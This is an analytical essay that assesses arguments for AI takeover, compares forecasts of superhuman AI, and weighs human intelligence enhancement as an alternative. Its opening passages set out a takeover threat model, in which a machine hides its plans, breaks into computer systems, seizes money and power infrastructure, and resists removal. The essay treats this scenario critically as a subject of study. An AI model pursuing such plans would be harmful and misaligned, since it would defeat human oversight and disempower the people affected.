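Premise 1 is most plausible for machines that displace people against their will. People who resist can switch off computers, freeze bank accounts, change laws and use weapons. To defeat them, a machine would have to break into computer systems, hide its plans, obtain money and keep power stations running, probably all at once. If it were bad at any of these, its opponents could exploit that weakness. This is why writers on AI takeover usually imagine a machine that is generally superior to humans. A narrower system might still do terrible damage, but that is easier than governing afterwards.

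Many of them also argue by analogy that because people dominate chimpanzees through greater intelligence, a machine that exceeded us by as much would dominate us. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks this gets the history wrong. Individual people outperform chimpanzees at most mental tasks, but chimpanzees have better working memory and can beat people at some video games. People came to dominate because language, learning from others and cooperation let each generation build on the tools and knowledge of the last. A single human brain accomplishes little in isolation. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, yet for thousands of years they had no science and little technology.

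Vinding also argues that the step from chimpanzees to modern humans can't happen twice. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas people already have theories that explain most of what they see, so a machine could improve those theories but couldn't repeat the step from having none to having some. He uses chess to show that the best humans may not be so far from the limit. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's highest was 2882, and estimates put the best possible player at around 3600, which makes the gap between Carlsen and a beginner more than three times the gap between him and the best possible player.

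The chess example is weaker than it looks. Ratings come from results, and a very strong player can often hold a perfect one to a draw, which limits how much higher the perfect player's rating can be. War, business and politics may have no such limit. Even in chess, a player rated about 700 points below an opponent would score less than 2% of the available points over many games, and a similar disadvantage would be dangerous for someone fighting a machine for control of a country.

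His argument about culture is stronger, but it applies mainly to a single, very intelligent machine. Language models have already learned from much of what people have written, so they don't have to build a culture from nothing. Copies of a model can also share what they learn and work together. If power comes from cooperation and accumulated knowledge, large groups of machines could be quite powerful even if none was much more intelligent than a person.

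They would still lack authority. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, not because he out-thinks everyone else. This makes a takeover through intelligence alone less likely. But people can give authority to a machine, as Albania did in a small way. A system that already ran a country's payments and electricity would need far less intelligence to resist removal than one that had to seize them first. So the intelligence advantage that premise 1 requires shrinks as people voluntarily hand over more control.

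A machine could have great power without taking power away from people. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most arguments about takeover try to show that AI systems might seize vast power, and that a further argument is needed to show that this would disempower humanity. One country can become much stronger than its neighbours and still leave them to govern themselves. If a machine did the same, people would be relying on its restraint, and it is hard to know in advance whether they could.

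### Laws that reserve decisions to people

A law can keep a decision with people however capable machines become. For example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

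The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. European data protection authorities have tried to close it by saying that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about Schufa, a German agency that only calculates credit scores and leaves banks to decide whom to refuse. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score.

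The EU's AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or right to public benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties do not yet bind Albania, as MIR Online notes.

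A bank may have to offer a human review even if its program makes fewer mistakes than its staff. The studies of bail judges suggest that many reviewers would make the program's decisions less accurate. But a reviewer can look at evidence the program never had. In the Robodebt example, an official with the student's payslips could have cancelled the A$5,525 debt in a few minutes.

Laws like these can be costly for the firms that must follow them, so rivalry between companies and countries may weaken them over time. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing the freeways could make Waymo's trips longer and change how their cost compares with Uber's or Lyft's. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways anyway, until the company satisfies the state that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from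 freeways after construction zone incidents*). Until then, anyone taking a taxi on the freeway from San Francisco to San Jose needs one with a human driver.

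## Expert forecasts and surveys

Expert opinion is useful evidence about when somebody may build a machine more intelligent than humans, but weak evidence that one already exists, because people can test existing machines directly. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had worked on research papers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed and 3.9% said nobody could build it. Only 5.9%, about six people, thought superintelligence existed. They could all try the same public models, so they probably disagreed mainly about what the definition requires, which a survey can't settle.

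After Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* that two South African experts agreed on the test for it but disagreed about the result.

### The forecast for 2027

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

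Only top-expert-dominating AI would clearly make premise 2 false. A superhuman AI researcher might not be able to do much besides AI research, although its makers could use it to build more general machines.

The main evidence for the new forecast is a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (Speed-ups multiply, so 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7.) In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%.

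They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try next, gives July or September 2027. Extending people's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated give late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

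The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on recent information from one company, Anthropic, and outsiders can't check much of that information. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redacted evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

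In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also complains that many forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

The AI Futures Project had moved in the other direction a year earlier. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034. In the spring, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the dates only slightly. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence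 changes, and the group deserves credit for publishing each revision. But if one partly secret report can move a forecast by years, the forecast might move back after the next report.

### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in an interview on 27 November. According to the summary in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

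Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mostly over what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AIs find more efficient ways to use it, which produces still better AIs, and so on. If this continues for long enough, research might make ten years of progress in six months. Chalmers left open whether such gains would continue. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be highly confident in such a loop. Kokotajlo expects that AI will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear fairly quickly.

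Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

What happens by 2029 will be only weak evidence of whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better forecaster. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, the arrival of such AI by then would be 2.5 times as likely on his forecast as on Erdil's (50% against 20%), and its absence would be 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's as on his (80% against 50%).

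Their records on shorter forecasts may not help either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores imply for the rest of the economy.

### What surveys of researchers ask

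The newest large survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, a research group that has run it four times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042.

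Earlier answers to the same question were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which is still widely quoted. AI Impacts published the newest answers in September 2026, but researchers gave them in December 2024, so even these are old.

The date depends heavily on the question's wording. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and consistent answers would be close together. AI Impacts doesn't know why they aren't. One possible reason is that "occupations" makes people think of judges and priests, whom they might not want to replace.

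Survey forecasts are also uncertain because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three researchers put the chance of machines more intelligent than humans by 2040 at 90%, 45% and 30%. The mean is 55%, so the group's forecast reaches a 50% chance before 2040, but the median is 45%, which puts that date after 2040.

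The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is more recent. Its organisers asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and their definition has two parts:

- A commercially available AI system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

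LEAP then asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. The median forecast of when this would happen, assuming it does, was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The experts therefore gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%, because half of 80% is 40%. Their chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The forecast is also partly about how panellists will vote, and some of them might refuse to call anything AGI.

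People have misread LEAP's results before. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for example, wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description. Forecasters who were certain of moderate progress could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

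### Different events behind the dates

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Scott Alexander, for instance, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a lower bar than beating the best expert at nearly everything.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
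| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

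Differing definitions can't explain all of the disagreement over dates. Lifland and colleagues use one of the most demanding definitions in the table but give the earliest date, so they expect faster progress than the others do.

Several of these events also include conditions unrelated to intelligence, such as cost. A machine that outperformed every professional at six times the cost would not be AGI by LEAP's definition, but it would make premise 2 false for non-physical work.

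None of the dates is a forecast of when machines will actually take over people's work. Alexander treats that as a separate question, and gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. The delay he has in mind comes from regulation and the time organisations take to change. Scorecards and Robodebt took over decisions without AI of this kind, so displacement can also come before it.

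### Forecasts that were too late

Recent forecasts of what AI could do were mostly too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what people had expected. AI researchers' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters and the public, but they still underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the same survey's date of 2042 for machines that do every task better than people, since mathematics is one of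 those tasks.

Just before Alpöge announced his proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the date they really expected was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

AI has nearly reached or passed some forecasts well ahead of time. In a LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming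 benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

A single wrong assumption can make a long-range forecast badly wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's influential model. According to the review, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 3.7, and 200% growth by 243.

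### Forecasts that were too early

Famous predictions by individuals, by contrast, have often expected AI to advance too quickly. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The wrong ones included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2025 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often experts are right.

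In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, on a small scale and with a safety monitor in each car.

Most of the forecasts that predicted too late a date were about tests with a definite score, while most of those that predicted too early a date were about jobs. This suggests that machines surpass humans at narrow tasks sooner than people expect, but take longer than expected to go from there to doing a whole job. Todd's record also fits this pattern, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

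### Who answers and what they stand to gain

AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it samples from. Those researchers are the most likely to have used unreleased models. But expertise may improve forecasts less than one would expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

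The most alarmed forecasters are a small group who know each other. Mother Jones notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has given similar warnings. If ten people move their forecasts earlier after reading the same METR report, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Some of these forecasters also work for organisations that attract more attention and money when the danger seems near.

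Company leaders have an incentive to predict early dates because investors pay for expected growth, but these leaders also see new models before anyone else. Todd found that their predictions had been only slightly too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

Forecasters can also react too strongly to news. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market moved from a 5% chance to a more than 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low.

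Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing to a prediction, but argues that it is unlikely to come true and should have included intermediate steps. Early 2027 is weeks away. The public models that Epoch AI tested in November fell short of its standard for employees, though Anthropic may have a better model that it hasn't released.

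## The argument that enhancing people is the simpler route

Forecasts of superhuman machines vary widely, so improving the people who already make decisions may look like a safer plan. According to Premise 3, it also requires fewer assumptions than building a more intelligent machine.

The argument is strongest when it relies on what people already have. Human intelligence exists, so nobody has to show that it is possible. People also have human values and an established legal status. A judge whose memory improved would still be a judge, and her rulings could be appealed as before. Even small gains would help immediately, since a minister who understood a budget slightly better could make slightly better decisions without anyone creating a new kind of mind.

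In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, adds a "reversal test", asking whether making people less intelligent would lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI. He thinks it would not, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. He admits that this is not a proof. Even a proof would show only that raising intelligence is desirable, not that it is easy.

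### Licklider, Engelbart and Vinge

The early writers on this subject wanted to raise human ability with computers. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. If a machine had done all this preparation instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). But the 85% figure comes from one man observing himself, and he hoped he was not typical.

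Licklider wanted a partnership in which people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged results while computers did the routine work. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that people would have about 15 years to use the partnership before then, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500. He also noticed that in some large computer systems the human operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate, so some people in 1960 were already helping machines that nobody thought were more intelligent than they were.

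In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as one system. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. By this definition, a better filing system can augment someone's intellect without changing their brain.

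The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came closest to premise 3. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called intelligence amplification "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. His proposals included letting teams of people and programs enter chess tournaments, building better tools for group work and linking computers directly to the brain. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

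However, Vinge wanted AI research to continue alongside amplification, and expected each to help the other. He had hoped amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but after reviewing his own proposals he could not say that it was. He wrote that humans evolved through deadly competition, so a creature built from scratch might be more benign.

His argument that amplification is easier was also stronger in 1993, when people could either improve a brain that worked or build a machine that did not yet exist. Even in 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treated the path to AI as less clear than the path to biological enhancement, according to a reading group's summary, *SRG 4*. Today AI developers also start from something that works, and they can improve it in small steps.

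### AI that supports human judgement

The AI researcher Erik Larson and the investor Chee-We Ng make a similar case in *Augmented Human Intelligence*. According to the publisher's description, they argue that developers should build systems that extend human judgement rather than try to build autonomous superintelligent agents. They say that current models find statistical patterns without grasping meaning, consequence or purpose, and that intelligence comes from interacting with the world.

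Even if AI models lack understanding, it does not follow that people should keep making the decisions. Calculating a ratio of assets to liabilities requires no understanding, yet the ratio predicted bankruptcies better than most of the loan officers in a study Dawes described. Understanding is a reason to involve a person only if it improves the decision, as it would have when Robodebt mishandled irregular earnings.

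Whether a tool supports people or replaces them depends partly on its design. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) distinguishes collaborative tools, which work with an expert, from automation tools, such as dishwashers and electronic toll collectors, which work without oversight. It describes a radiology AI designed for automation, although nobody could yet automate a radiologist's whole job. The radiologist had to choose between the software's best guess and her own judgement. The article predicts that developers will build more collaborative tools for radiology, which would keep the radiologist's expertise in use.

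### What parsimony can compare

One justification for using Occam's razor to rank explanations comes from probability. An explanation that requires both A and B to be true can't be more probable than one that requires only A. But this reasoning applies only when one explanation includes all the assumptions of the other. The plans to build a machine and to enhance people rest on different assumptions, so counting assumptions does not show which plan is more likely to work.

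Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan to build a machine has three unproven steps. Each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The plan's chance of success is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

or about 51%. If a plan to enhance people has only one unproven step, with a 40% chance of working, it has fewer steps but worse odds. If that one step had a 60% chance, the enhancement plan would have better odds.

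The number of steps also depends on how finely someone divides the plan. "Make people more intelligent" sounds like one step. But Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, divides one version of it, making a baby from a cell with many gene variants linked to high IQ, into four:

1. Find out which genome to aim for. He considers this solved well enough.
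2. Make a cell with that genome. He thinks this is probably not very hard.
3. Find out which epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control how genes are used, leads to healthy development. Scientists do not fully understand this.
4. Produce a cell in that state. He calls this the main bottleneck.

An advocate of AI could equally describe the rival plan as a single step, "keep improving current models", but neither description changes the odds. Benson-Tilsen himself multiplies probabilities in his *FAQ* (2026) to explain why he prefers genetic methods to enhancing adults. Nobody has a clear method for making adults much more intelligent, so he multiplies the chance of finding one by the chance of carrying it out.

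People also choose between plans by cost, time and risk. In the invented example, the machine plan has a 51% chance of success and the enhancement plan has a 40% chance. If their chances of causing a disaster were 10% and 1%, the machine plan would add 11 percentage points to the chance of success and 9 to the chance of disaster. If nothing else mattered, enhancement would be the better choice whenever a disaster would be more than about 1.2 times as bad as success would be good (11 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.2). A defender of premise 3 could therefore be wrong about parsimony but right to prefer enhancement. The case would then depend on evidence about the risks, which counting assumptions does not provide.

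### Enlarging a bird or building a 747

Eliezer Yudkowsky once argued that AI was probably the easier route. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he compared enhancing a human brain with enlarging a bird to the size of a 747. The bird can already fly, but nobody could enlarge it that much and keep it flying without understanding aerodynamics. Anyone who understood aerodynamics that well would find it easier to build an aeroplane.

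He applied this to the extreme case of scanning a brain into a computer and upgrading it. By the time engineers could do that, he argued, they would have far more computing power than they needed to build AI, and probably a much better understanding of thought. Brains are also hard to change safely because they evolved to work within narrow limits. Altering the balance of the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells can be enough to cause schizophrenia or another disorder.

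This is a good reply to Vinge, because engineers can make only limited use of evolution's solution if they can't understand it. It is weaker against the argument for genetic selection, because selection copies what already works. Researchers can find gene variants that are more common in people with high test scores without knowing how those variants affect thought, much as farmers bred heavier cattle before anyone knew about genes.

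But copying is less reassuring if the aim is to go far beyond anyone who has lived. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived, so there is probably nobody at that level to study. Premise 3's claim that enhancement needs no new kind of mind is much more plausible for small gains.

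Yudkowsky also pointed out a different problem with small gains. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 gives humanity no new ability, since plenty of people already have an IQ that high. This matters for a scientific problem that nobody alive can solve, but less for courts and ministries, where thousands of ordinary officials make decisions and raising the average could do a lot of good.

### The years a child needs to grow up

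An embryo with improved genes would not become a useful researcher or official for at least 15 to 20 years. Benson-Tilsen accepts this but doubts that enhancing adults would be faster, because each experiment on an adult brain might take months or years and researchers would need many in succession. He also doubts that AGI, by which he means a system likely to take over the world soon after its creation, is as close as many people think.

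He argues that enhancement would be valuable even if it came late. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, and would cause human extinction unless people had first found a way to prevent it. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is

$$0.95^{40} - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.13 - 0.08 = 0.05$$

Finding the solution in 40 years instead of 50 would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. If the chance of AGI is 10% a year, the reduction would be about one point, which he still considers very valuable.

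Under the same assumptions, this plan can do little alone. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 10% a year, it is 88%. A child conceived today would therefore probably still be growing up when AGI arrived. This is a good reason to invest something in enhancement as a long-term project, but not to rely on it instead of preparing for AI. Benson-Tilsen himself calls working to halt AGI development a top priority.

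### Limits set by skulls and metabolism

Evolution has already had a long time to improve the brain. Benson-Tilsen discusses Algernon's law, the principle that any change evolution could have made but didn't is probably useless or harmful to reproduction. If greater intelligence helped our ancestors have more descendants, an easy way to increase it must have had some other disadvantage, such as making the brain use too much energy.

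There are ways around this. A brain that needs more food was a serious handicap in a famine but is barely one for people with plenty to eat. Parents may also value intelligence more than the number of their descendants. And engineers can use materials that were never available to evolution. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that connect its regions, so one proposal is to add artificial connections. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect would probably need more than a million of them. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes tend to kill brain cells where they go in.

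Even with better implants, a brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas the owner of an AI system can add more computers. If people had to compete with machines on raw ability indefinitely, they would probably lose. But a minister doesn't need unlimited intelligence to set a good budget, and papers, colleagues and computers already let people work on problems too large for one person.

### Unequal access

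One of Vinge's reviewers warned that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would strengthen democracy if it were widely available, because the majority would be better at restraining people who do harm. If only a few had it, they might use it to escape regulation. He expects it to spread widely, since millions of babies are already born through IVF and much the same technology could also protect children from disease.

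Many parents can't afford IVF today, and a child whose parents couldn't pay for enhancement might remain at a disadvantage for life. AI can also concentrate power in the companies that own it, but a company can sell the same model to a billion people and give them all an improved version next year.

The legal standing that makes enhancement attractive also makes mistakes harder to correct. A government can switch off a faulty program, at least while it still has people who can do the program's work, but it can't do the same to a person or take back abilities that turn out to have bad effects. Benson-Tilsen also acknowledges that a baby can't consent to the procedure.

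### Halting AI first

Yudkowsky now favours enhancement, but only after a halt to frontier AI development. He and Nate Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that present researchers are nowhere near solving the alignment problem, which is how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue what people want. They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein could recognise their own mistakes well enough to solve it, given years or decades. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that such people might design better treaties and institutions.

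The main change is in Yudkowsky's view of which problem researchers can solve. In 2008 he hoped they would design a safe AI, and he saw being able to build safety into it from the start as an advantage. He and Soares now say companies "grow" AI systems whose workings nobody understands. They describe humans as "pre-aligned", since even the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

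Yudkowsky also became willing to rely on a halt to AI development. In 2008 he wrote that stopping a dangerous technology tends to require an impossible degree of agreement. He still saw no reasonable law that could delay AI for very long when Horgan interviewed him in 2016 for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. His view of timing has changed less. In 2008 he did not expect enhancement to arrive soon enough to affect AI much. He and Soares now say that it can't run alongside AI development, because even enhanced researchers could not solve alignment quickly enough in an arms race.

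This position therefore gives premise 3 little support. If building superhuman machines were the harder route, nobody would need to shut down AI companies to give enhancement time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhancement because they think it is safer. Their plan also assumes that governments would enforce a halt for decades, although Vinge argued that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets the technology first. It also assumes that alignment is very hard, which a review in Lawfare lists among the questions the book leaves open.

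One reader objected in the comments on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that human values might also change as intelligence increases. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They accept that an enhanced group might try to seize power, and recommend choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution. This is reasonable for small increases, but it makes the plan depend on institutional design as well as genetics.

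### Whether the two routes are rivals

The two routes compete for money and talent. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on faster enhancement. The routes might also compete for public support, since people would have less reason to take risks with AI if millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases. But Benson-Tilsen suspects this effect would not be very large, because many people who build AI want money, power or status.

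In other ways the routes help each other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI specialised in biotechnology might speed up enhancement. By Engelbart's definition, a language model that helps someone solve problems is already a form of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen disagrees, but he wants to raise the limit of human insight, while Engelbart wanted to improve what people can do with their tools. If premise 3 means enhancement in Engelbart's sense, better AI may be one way to achieve it.

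The same tool, however, can enhance people or displace them. Licklider left forming hypotheses to people, but Claude, not Alpöge, suggested the long chain of lifts in their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In UC San Diego Today's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot-Proof*, an author warns that AI, unlike earlier tools, can automate the whole process of thinking. A doctor who uses a program to find evidence she would have missed, and then makes up her own mind, is more capable than before. If she approves whatever it recommends, the program is making the decisions, even if her hospital bought it to enhance her judgement.

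## Trials and estimates of human enhancement

The objection to AI is partly that nobody has built a machine more intelligent than humans. Since the proposed alternative is human enhancement, we should also ask whether anyone has made people more intelligent, and by how much. Researchers have measured the effects of schooling, drugs, memory training, brain stimulation and AI tutors on people. They have only estimated the effects of choosing or editing embryos, because no group of children chosen for intelligence has grown up and been tested.

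### What an IQ point measures

An intelligence test compares a person with others of the same age. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Someone who goes from 100 to 105 overtakes about 13% of the population, but going from 130 to 135 means overtaking only about 1%, because about one person in 44 scores above 130 and one in 102 above 135.

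Scores also vary by luck. If the same person takes a test twice, 30 days apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average, according to the blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Researchers can detect a two-point gain across thousands of people, because luck averages out, but nobody could notice it in one person.

People can improve their test scores without gaining broader ability. Someone who memorises the words in a vocabulary test will do better on that test and no better at anything else. Psychologists therefore look for transfer, an improvement on tasks unlike the ones a person practised. Training would need to transfer to help a minister or a judge, because their work is different from answering test questions.

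### Schooling

People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, partly because children with high scores stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 people, from three kinds of study that try to separate this from any effect of education itself.

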